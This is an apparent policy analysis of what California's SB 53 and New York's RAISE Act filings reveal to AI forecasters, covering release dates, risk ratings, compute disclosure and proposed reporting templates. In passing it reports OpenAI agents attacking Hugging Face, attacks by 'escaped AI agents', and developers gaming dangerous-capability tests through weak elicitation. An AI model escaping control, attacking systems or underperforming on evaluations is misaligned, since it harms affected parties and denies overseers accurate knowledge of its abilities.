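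The states may still learn more than the EU about models that companies haven't released. Most of the AI Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, whereas California's quarterly summaries concern internal use. An official who could read both sets of filings would learn the size of many training runs from the EU filings and something about the risks of unreleased models from the California ones.

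For now, California officials can't count on seeing the European figures. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement could help American regulators, but independent forecasters would still depend on what companies and governments chose to publish.

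## Which forecasting questions can the filings answer?

AI companies could answer six questions that forecasters often ask about them from their own records. Forecasters can partly answer three of these, on release dates and risk thresholds, using the filings that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. For the other three, they have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

| Question | Do required filings answer it? | Why | What companies volunteer |
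|---|---|---|---|
| When will a developer's next flagship model appear? | Partly | Reports date past releases, but nobody has to announce plans | Hints and previews |
| How often do developers release models? | Partly | Each report has a release date, but models below the computing threshold need no report | Announcements and extra system cards |
| When will a developer first declare a given capability threshold reached? | Partly | Readers can expect a report to mention a crossing, but the company can redefine the threshold | Detailed results behind the verdict |
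| How fast is training compute growing? | Not at all | No clause requires the figure | Occasional remarks by executives |
| How far ahead are unreleased models? | Not at all | The summaries on internal use are confidential | Charts from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| How much does AI speed up AI research? | Not at all | No clause requires a measure of it | Figures from Google and OpenAI |

### A forecast from Google's release dates

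The release date is the only measurement that every transparency report must contain, so the filings should help most with forecasting release timing. Google's 2026 releases are a fair test of this. Outsiders can't tell which Gemini models took more than 10^26 operations to train, so the list below relies on announcements and press reports. It includes the Gemini 4 family and the last model before it that wasn't in Google's faster, cheaper Flash class.

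*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, described Argon on 30 September as Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in over seven months. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was therefore released in February. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

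| Model | Release in 2026 | Gap since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February | Not in this series |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | About 240 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 15 days at most |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon | By 18 November | 21 days at most for each |

The four gaps average about 69 days, but the first lasted eight months and the other three averaged 12 days. The standard deviation is about 114 days, so the average alone is a poor guide to the next release.

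A simple model gives a range. Suppose that releases come at random, at a constant average rate. After *n* gaps that total *T* days, the chance that the next gap lasts longer than *t* days is

*P*(gap > *t*) = (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^*n*.

The forecast depends heavily on which gaps go in:

| Gaps used | Middle forecast for the next release | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Only those between Gemini 4 models (*n* = 3, *T* = 36) | 27 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 to 19 January 2027 |
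| All four (*n* = 4, *T* = 276) | 9 January 2027 | 22 November 2026 to late September 2027 |

Faisal's article, published on 30 November, still counted four Gemini 4 models, so the earlier of the two middle forecasts had probably already missed, though such a miss is well within that forecast's range.

The model's assumption is also doubtful, because Google appears to release a family of models in a burst and then spend months on the next one. The short gaps are therefore weak evidence of when a new generation will arrive. Treating the Gemini 4 family as a single release leaves only the eight-month gap. With *n* = 1 and *T* = 240, the 90% range runs from 13 days to more than 12 years. One year of release dates can't support a useful forecast of the next generation without other information.

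Company statements are probably a better source for that question. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, gave Gemini 4 a roughly 90% chance of being generally available by the end of 2027, based on a statement by Google's parent company and on how earlier launches had gone. Argon arrived more than 14 months before that deadline. No law required the parent company to confirm anything about Gemini 4 in advance.

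The dates in the list also depend on what counts as deployment. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Artificial Analysis reported that day that selected users were getting it. Kavukcuoglu's post of 13 October announced its release to developers, businesses and the public. If the selected users were working with Argon and not mainly testing it, Google may have deployed it in the legal sense in September. The two dates are 13 days apart, and using the earlier one raises the average gap between Gemini 4 models from 12 days to 16.

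The word "flagship" causes more trouble, because it can exclude cheaper models that outperform the previous flagship. On Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30 points, Gemini 3.8 Flash 41, and Argon 53. Nearly half of the improvement from one large model to the next had already reached users in a cheaper one. Someone who tracked only the large models would have recorded more than seven months without progress, followed by a jump.

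### Settling forecasts with risk ratings

Forecasters have used safety frameworks and system cards to settle questions since before either law existed. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. Four of the questions were about whether, by 31 December 2025, OpenAI would report a risk score (before accounting for safeguards) under its Preparedness Framework that was higher than its o1-preview model's. The version of one question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), asked about "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN", meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

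Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Category | Score needed for a Yes | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, with more than eight months of the forecast period left. The new version tracked only three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a progress report on the survey, explains that two of the questions had already resolved because OpenAI had rated its Deep Research tool Medium in cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium in model autonomy. If o3-mini had come out a few months later, the autonomy question would have had no matching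 category in the new version either.

OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and into its rules on model behavior and political use, so nobody could say whether a model had reached the High level for persuasion. The survey's median forecast of 40% therefore can't be scored.

The CBRN question is the hardest to resolve. In the progress report, the expected answer was "ambiguous", because the new framework tracked the risk differently. Epoch AI later listed it as a Yes, noting that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of High by giving novices meaningfully better help. Both answers are defensible, but the question was about what OpenAI would report, and it no longer reported on that category in that form.

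How the organizers settled this one question largely determines how good the forecasters look. A standard measure, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. With CBRN as a Yes, the median forecasts score

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50%. Without CBRN, they score

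(0.40² + 0.35²) / 2 ≈ 0.14,

which is respectable.

The progress report listed o1-preview's starting levels as Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. Epoch AI must be right, since a question about reaching Medium in cybersecurity would otherwise have been answered on the day it opened.

The same survey's forecasts were more accurate for benchmarks, whose definitions stayed the same. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. Many respondents had wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Forecasting what a company's filings will show partly means forecasting what the company will choose to disclose.

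### Ratings that arrived early

In July 2025, Metaculus opened a set of questions on when OpenAI will "first report" that a model has reached each level of its newer framework. The questions stay open until 2041, and readers can now compare the forecasts recorded on the site with what OpenAI has reported.

| Level | Forecast date | Forecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | 20 April 2026 | 1 | 5 February 2026, as a precaution |
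| Cybersecurity, Critical | 23 April 2027 | 1 | 3 September 2026 |
| Biological and chemical, High | 14 April 2026 | 1 | Epoch AI counted the similar CBRN level as reached in 2025 |
| AI self-improvement, High | 16 December 2028 | 45 | By 17 November 2026 |

The forecasts come from Metaculus' pages on *cybersecurity risk levels* (2025), *biological chemical risk levels* (2025) and *self-improvement risk levels* (2025). All four events happened earlier than forecast. The first three rows each show one person's opinion, so they are weak evidence about forecasters in general. The fourth is stronger evidence because it reflects 45 forecasters. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in self-improvement, which EconoTimes reported in November, came at least 25 months before the group's forecast date. On a prediction market for the same question, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*,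 the probability of a date before the first half of 2027 was at one point only 31%.

The misses could mean that AI advanced faster than people expected, that OpenAI rated its models more cautiously than they expected, or both. The ratings can't separate the two explanations. It is also unclear whether the precautionary rating of 5 February counts as a report that the model reached High.

Anthropic's older policy caused a dispute over this. The policy sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and in May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The person responsible for settling the market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* proposed to resolve it as Yes, but another participant objected that Anthropic was "specifically not claiming" that the model was ASL-3. The rules of a similar market, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems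 is ASL-4 or higher*, avoid this problem by requiring a statement "without hedging", but they quote a policy in which ASL-4 was "not yet defined".

Anthropic then rewrote the policy while forecasting questions about ASL-4 were still open. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the February 2026 version the policy's most significant update yet. By July, Anthropic's document was organized around risk reports and a safety roadmap, with an appendix of "Notes on ASLs". A market copied from Metaculus, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, at one point showed a 55% chance of ASL-4 before the second half of 2029. Some of the remaining 45% may reflect the chance that Anthropic will never use the label again, whatever its models can do.

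Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic had to file a prospectus, known as an S-1, with the US securities regulator. According to FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027*, the company stated in the S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The statement covers the company as a whole and names no model, while recent system cards put the current models below the threshold. FutureSearch therefore concluded that the S-1 didn't settle its question about ASL-4. If the question had been about the company instead of a model, the same documents could have led to the opposite answer.

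SB 53 helps a little. A large developer can still remove a category, but question writers will learn of it from the published changes. They can prepare for this by naming the version of the framework, stating whether a precautionary rating counts, and specifying how the question resolves if the category disappears.

### Growth in training compute

Neither law makes developers publish how many operations they use in training, so readers could not tell from two required reports a year apart whether training compute had stayed the same or grown a hundredfold.

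Few developers fill the gap voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers publish, scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition, published the month before SB 53 took effect, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

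The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much more secretive any one company became, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But companies still got low marks for disclosing compute, so forecasters can't expect them to volunteer the figure when the laws don't require it.

The alternative to filings is outside estimates, which can be wrong by a lot. Nesov cut his estimate of the computing power behind several Claude models by a factor of four after a single statement from Anthropic. If the computing power behind leading models grows about fourfold a year, as in the estimate Bommasani and colleagues cited, that correction equals a year of growth.

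### The lead of unreleased models

To measure how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, a forecaster needs to know when a company first had a model with a given ability in-house and when it released one. Required reports can provide only the release date.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune that an internally deployed OpenAI model looked "awfully like" it had met the company's criteria for Critical cyber capability (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). The article appeared on 25 July, 40 days before OpenAI published its first Critical rating, for GPT-6 Astra. If Calvin was right, a model met the criteria at least 40 days before OpenAI published a Critical rating. No public filing shows whether he was right, and if he was wrong, the case isn't evidence of how far internal capabilities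 run ahead of published ratings.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. A Critical rating can become public long after those safeguards should have started, so the delay matters for safety as well as forecasting.

The charts of internal models that Anthropic and OpenAI published in recent weeks are the best public evidence on this question. With a year of such charts, a reader could match each internal model to the release that equaled it and calculate how many months ahead it was, but only if each company kept the same scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one independent scale, which combines many benchmarks to compare models over time. But Epoch AI can't place a model on it until somebody publishes the model's benchmark scores.

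### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Companies have recently volunteered more information on this question than on any other. Google's safety report on Argon, published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that some components are "getting automated, but humans remain involved".

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

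A steady index is reasonable evidence against a dramatic speedup, because a lab whose AI was greatly accelerating its research should see the index rise faster. It's weaker evidence against a moderate speedup, because AI could be making research faster while the problems get harder, and the two effects could cancel out. Outsiders also can't rerun an internal index to check that its definition has stayed constant.

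The 88% figure sounds more decisive than it is. Suppose that all code changes once took the same amount of human time, that 12% now take none, and that each of the others takes a fraction *r* of the old time. The number of changes per hour of human work then rises by a factor of

1 / (0.88 × *r*).

If people spend as long as before on the changes they are involved in (*r* = 1), output per hour rises by 14%. If they spend half as long, it more than doubles, and if they spend a tenth as long, it rises more than elevenfold. All three cases fit the published figure. The share would be much more useful if Google published it every year, along with the hours.

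Google has published a longer series on a related quantity, the share of its new code generated by AI. That share was 25% in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. It measures only how much of the code AI generated, and human developers still reviewed that code, so the share can rise quickly while research speeds up very little. Another increase of 25 percentage points would bring it to 100%, after which it could not rise further.

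Within weeks of the October report, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He also credited it for the faster launch schedule, but did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

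The two accounts can both be true. AI tools could be an important help without yet making the whole research process significantly faster, and they may have improved between the assessment and the interview. The October account deserves more weight for now because it comes from a formal assessment with figures. An updated index would show whether the trend has since changed.

OpenAI has also published data voluntarily. AInauten's *Research acceleration*, a short summary of an OpenAI publication, lists agent use, experiment speed and task complexity among the subjects covered. The summary warns that the figures come from a company that sells agents, and that running more experiments in parallel doesn't prove the results are better.

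By the end of November, the three leading American developers had each assessed roughly the same subject. Google found no significant acceleration, Anthropic stated that it had met its research threshold as a company, and OpenAI rated a model High for self-improvement. Because each used its own definition, a reader can't conclude from these results that Google is behind the other two.

Neither law required Google to publish its index or the share of code changes that needed a human. Google covers research automation in its chapter on loss of control, so SB 53 might require a summary of that assessment for a covered model, but not the figures. If the next safety report omits the 88%, the series will end after one data point.

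## What would make the filings better data, and who can require it?

Five changes would fix most of the filings' faults as data. New York's DFS office could probably make most of them by issuing a rule, while California would need new legislation for nearly all of them. Congress could override both states.

| Change | Who could make it in New York | Who could make it in California |
|---|---|---|
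| One template with fixed fields | DFS office, by rule | Legislature |
| Training compute, reported in bands | DFS office, by rule | Legislature |
| A core set of repeated tests | DFS office, by rule, if it hires technical staff | Legislature, perhaps as part of state-set safety standards |
| A permanent archive of every version | DFS office, by rule or on its own website | Legislature |
| Fuller yearly reports on incidents | DFS office, with its present powers | OES for more detailed counts; legislature for a wider definition of an incident |

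### A template with fixed fields

The template idea is older than both laws. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote the California working group's report, and several co-authors proposed that AI developers publish regular reports like those of social media companies. Social media companies each pick their own figures and definitions, so the paper proposed that someone other than the developer specify the contents and that every developer use the same format. Bommasani and his co-authors took the fields from the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and checked them against six government policies. They argued that because the policies overlapped, one well-designed report could lower the cost of complying with several governments' requirements.

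SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopted the report without the standard format. A forecaster needs far fewer than 100 fields. For the October model in the invented series of task lengths, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model D, built on Model C with further training |
| Training finished | 20 August 2026 |
| First used inside the company | 25 August 2026 |
| Core test run | 10 September 2026 |
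| Released | 1 October 2026 |
| Training compute | Between 3.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations |
| Framework in force | Version 2.1 |
| Cyberattack threshold | Not ruled out |
| Core test | Software tasks, version 3, one attempt per task, safeguards off |
| Result | 16 hours (95% range: 8 to 32) |
| Model C on the same version | 8 hours (95% range: 4 to 16) |
| Outside check | An independent evaluator repeated the test and got 14 hours |
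| Earlier versions of this record | None |

A developer that has written a system card would already have nearly all of this. The second result for Model C may be the most valuable entry, because it lets a reader continue the series even if the test changed after Model C's release. "Not ruled out" distinguishes a precautionary verdict from a demonstrated ability.

The current laws would not require a report on this model, because its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. A template would therefore help most if it covered every model a large developer releases. That would probably require legislation in both states.

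### Compute in bands

Developers have a fair reason to keep exact operation counts private, because a rival that knew both the count and the model's abilities could work out how efficiently the developer trains. Reporting only the range, or band, that the count falls in would reveal much less. If each band covered a factor of about 3.2 (half a power of ten), Nesov's two estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4.x models, 3 × 10^26 and 7.3 × 10^25, would fall in neighboring bands, and a filing would show which was closer.

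Bands are too coarse to measure a single year's growth. If a developer's largest training run moves up one band in a year, its compute could have grown by almost nothing or nearly tenfold. Over several years the picture gets clearer. A rise of four bands in three years means total growth of between 10^1.5 and 10^2.5, or between

10^(1.5/3) ≈ 3.2 and 10^(2.5/3) ≈ 6.8

times a year. That would be precise enough to test the estimate of fourfold yearly growth cited by the California working group.

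The trade-secret objection looks weak at this level of detail. Kaplan's December statement about Anthropic's models in effect voluntarily sorted a year of releases into two bands. A developer that still worried about rivals could publish its bands after a fixed delay of, say, six months.

### Tests that wear out

A core set of tests is harder to design. OpenAI relied on three cyber tests in February 2026 but used none of them to assess Astra in September. If a law passed in January had required those three, developers would have spent the autumn publishing scores from which readers could learn almost nothing.

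There is a good case for keeping the rules flexible. The American Enterprise Institute's report argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. It also supports such laws because they hold developers to their own safety commitments, which doesn't require everyone to use the same test.

Companies can also game a fixed test. A developer that wants a high score can train its model on similar questions or publish the best of several runs. On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may want a low score, since a high one can bring expensive safeguards, and it can get one by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Secret questions and an outside evaluator would reduce both problems. California may eventually have some of the computing equipment for such testing. SB 53 creates a consortium to build CalCompute,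 a public computing cluster that would support research and safety testing, according to a California Assembly analysis. Testing closed models would still require the developers' cooperation.

Regulators could handle aging by fixing the procedure for replacing tests instead of the tests themselves. A new test would enter the core set only after evaluators had run it on several models that had also taken the old one. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Each switch adds some error, though. If a typical switch shifts the series by half a doubling in either direction, and the errors are independent, then after four switches the typical error is

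0.5 × √4 = 1 doubling,

or three months of progress for the invented developer. That is tolerable for a forecast of the next few years. Running both tests on more models would shrink it.

Most of the template doesn't age in this way. Dates, version numbers, compute bands and the number of attempts will mean the same thing in 2030. A rule that fixed only these fields and let developers choose their tests would preserve most of the flexibility that the American Enterprise Institute values and still remove much of the guesswork from comparisons. If regulators can get only part of the package, these fields seem the best place to start.

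### An archive and better official counts

The easiest change would be an archive, with developers keeping every published version of a framework or report at a permanent address, alongside the list of changes that Zhu proposes. The DFS office could also post dated copies, since it already has to publish a list of the developers that register. Trade secrets are hardly an objection, because the text was already public. A developer that discovered a security risk in an old document could replace the relevant passage with a redaction notice.

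OES could improve its yearly report without waiting for the legislature. It could state how many companies sent summaries of risk from internal use and how many incident reports of each kind it received. It could also count the reports it judged not to qualify, which would help readers interpret a count of zero. These figures would not reveal what a summary contained, although OES might have to combine categories to keep companies anonymous.

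If states shared the reports they receive, they could also more easily remove duplicates filed in more than one state. Lawfare's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal is about oversight, but it could also let officials publish a single combined count.

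The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* advises the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as a decision that will shape California's approach for years. Requiring more detail would still let companies manage risk in their own way. A developer could keep its own thresholds but have to state each one precisely enough for an outsider to apply. The advice may reach OES quickly because one of the report's writers now works there. Another, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

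### New York's power to make rules

The RAISE Act lets the DFS office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could adopt a template without amending the law. As of 6 December 2026, the office doesn't appear to have proposed one. It made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), and it has started by registering developers. New York agencies normally have to allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so even if the office started in January, it probably couldn't adopt a template before spring 2027.

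New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes. That unit would find a required field much easier to check than a paragraph of prose, because a blank is obvious.

Companies might object that a New York template would bring back the differences between states that the March amendments removed. When Hochul signed the act, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". That objection is reasonable if each state writes its own form, but forecasters need only one state to require the data, since anyone can read a document posted online. SB 53 already lets developers put its required information in a larger document, so they could use the same report in both states with the New York form attached.

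New York's legislature could go further. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October. StateScoop describes several provisions that would produce new data:

- Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up work on future systems.
- They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.
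- The law would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, which would bring in rich companies with no public products yet.

The quarterly reports would address the question about research speed, which readers can't answer from the present filings. The reports would need a common definition, because the figures companies have volunteered so far measure different things. The public would learn little if the state kept the reports confidential, as it does with internal-use summaries. New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

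### California's November plan

Newsom has become much more open to regulating AI since he vetoed SB 1047. On 18 September 2026, he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to state law by 16 November (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He asked them how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, and reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order followed that summer's attacks by escaped AI agents and a public warning by a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic.

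The plan that the Governor of California released on 18 November proposes that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. It also calls for emergency shutdown powers and the authority to cap recursive self-improvement. Three proposals matter most for trend data:

- Independent testing during training and development could date an ability months before release. Forecasters would benefit only if the law also required publication of the results, even after a delay.
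- Transparency about automated AI research could create the series that Google and OpenAI have so far supplied only when they chose to.
- Wider incident reporting would produce counts large enough to analyze. If incidents were independent, a rise from 80 in one year to 120 in the next would be 40 / √(80 + 120) ≈ 2.8 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

A wider definition of an incident would also make new counts hard to compare with earlier ones. OES might report no incidents under the old definition and 80 under the new one even if nothing had changed inside the companies, so it would need to publish both counts for at least a year.

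These proposals are not binding until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. Most of the support in Newsroom America's account comes from safety advocates and the plan's advisers, so it is little evidence of how the bill would fare against industry opposition.

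### Who would bear the cost?

In August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called on California to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, arguing that large firms could absorb the costs of state rules but "early-stage teams often cannot".

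Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, now makes much the same argument about OpenAI's request. Kimura thinks the new duties could form a "moat" around established companies because complying would require more safety staff and monitoring technology, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI has said its own new safeguards caused great cost and delay to its research, which makes the concern about rivals plausible. But SB 53's heavier duties don't apply below its revenue limit, so rivals just above the limit are more likely to be hurt than small startups, which would bear these costs only if the legislature extended the duties to more companies.

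A template would be far cheaper than monitoring every training run, and a small developer could fill it in from records it already needs. OpenAI's request would lead companies to detect more incidents, but by itself it would add nothing to the public record. Outsiders would see a trend only if the law also required someone to publish the counts.

The sample record also avoids most of the industry's security objection, because it contains no test methods or details of defenses.

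### What Washington could change

Federal action is the largest threat to a continuous series of filings, but it might also produce a better series. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

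The administration has since focused on other kinds of state law. In July, a federal proposal objected to state AI rules on ideological grounds and singled out an already repealed Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

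xAI lost the first round. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. A ruling on those grounds gives little guidance on whether a state can make developers publish risk information.

An earlier case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), is closer. A federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. The court saw this as forcing companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could try the same argument against a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The argument would be weaker against a required field for a release date or a compute band, because those are plain facts. The entries most useful to forecasters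 may therefore also be the easiest to defend in court. No court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far.

Congress has more power than the president to end the state filings, and its position has changed quickly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have barred, for three years, state laws aimed at AI model development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The bill would instead have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If such a ban had begun in January 2027, California's series would probably have stopped after one year and New York's would never have started.

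A Senate draft in September also would have overridden state AI laws, while giving Washington the power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But by 4 December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, and none would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

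| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A license before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

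The SAFE AI Act would improve measurement the most. It would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would require repeated, dated measurements on a constant scale. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it has only one Republican sponsor.

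Another proposal, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, targets research automation and would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). It would give the federal government a closer view of the process that RAISE Act 2.0 would make companies report to New York.

Forecasters would be worse off if Congress replaced public state filings with confidential federal ones, even if those gave officials much better data. The Trump administration already reviews frontier models before release, and a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. A nonprofit watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret'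 Frontier AI Review*. If the federal filings were public instead, a year of filing under both systems would let readers connect the old data series to the new one.
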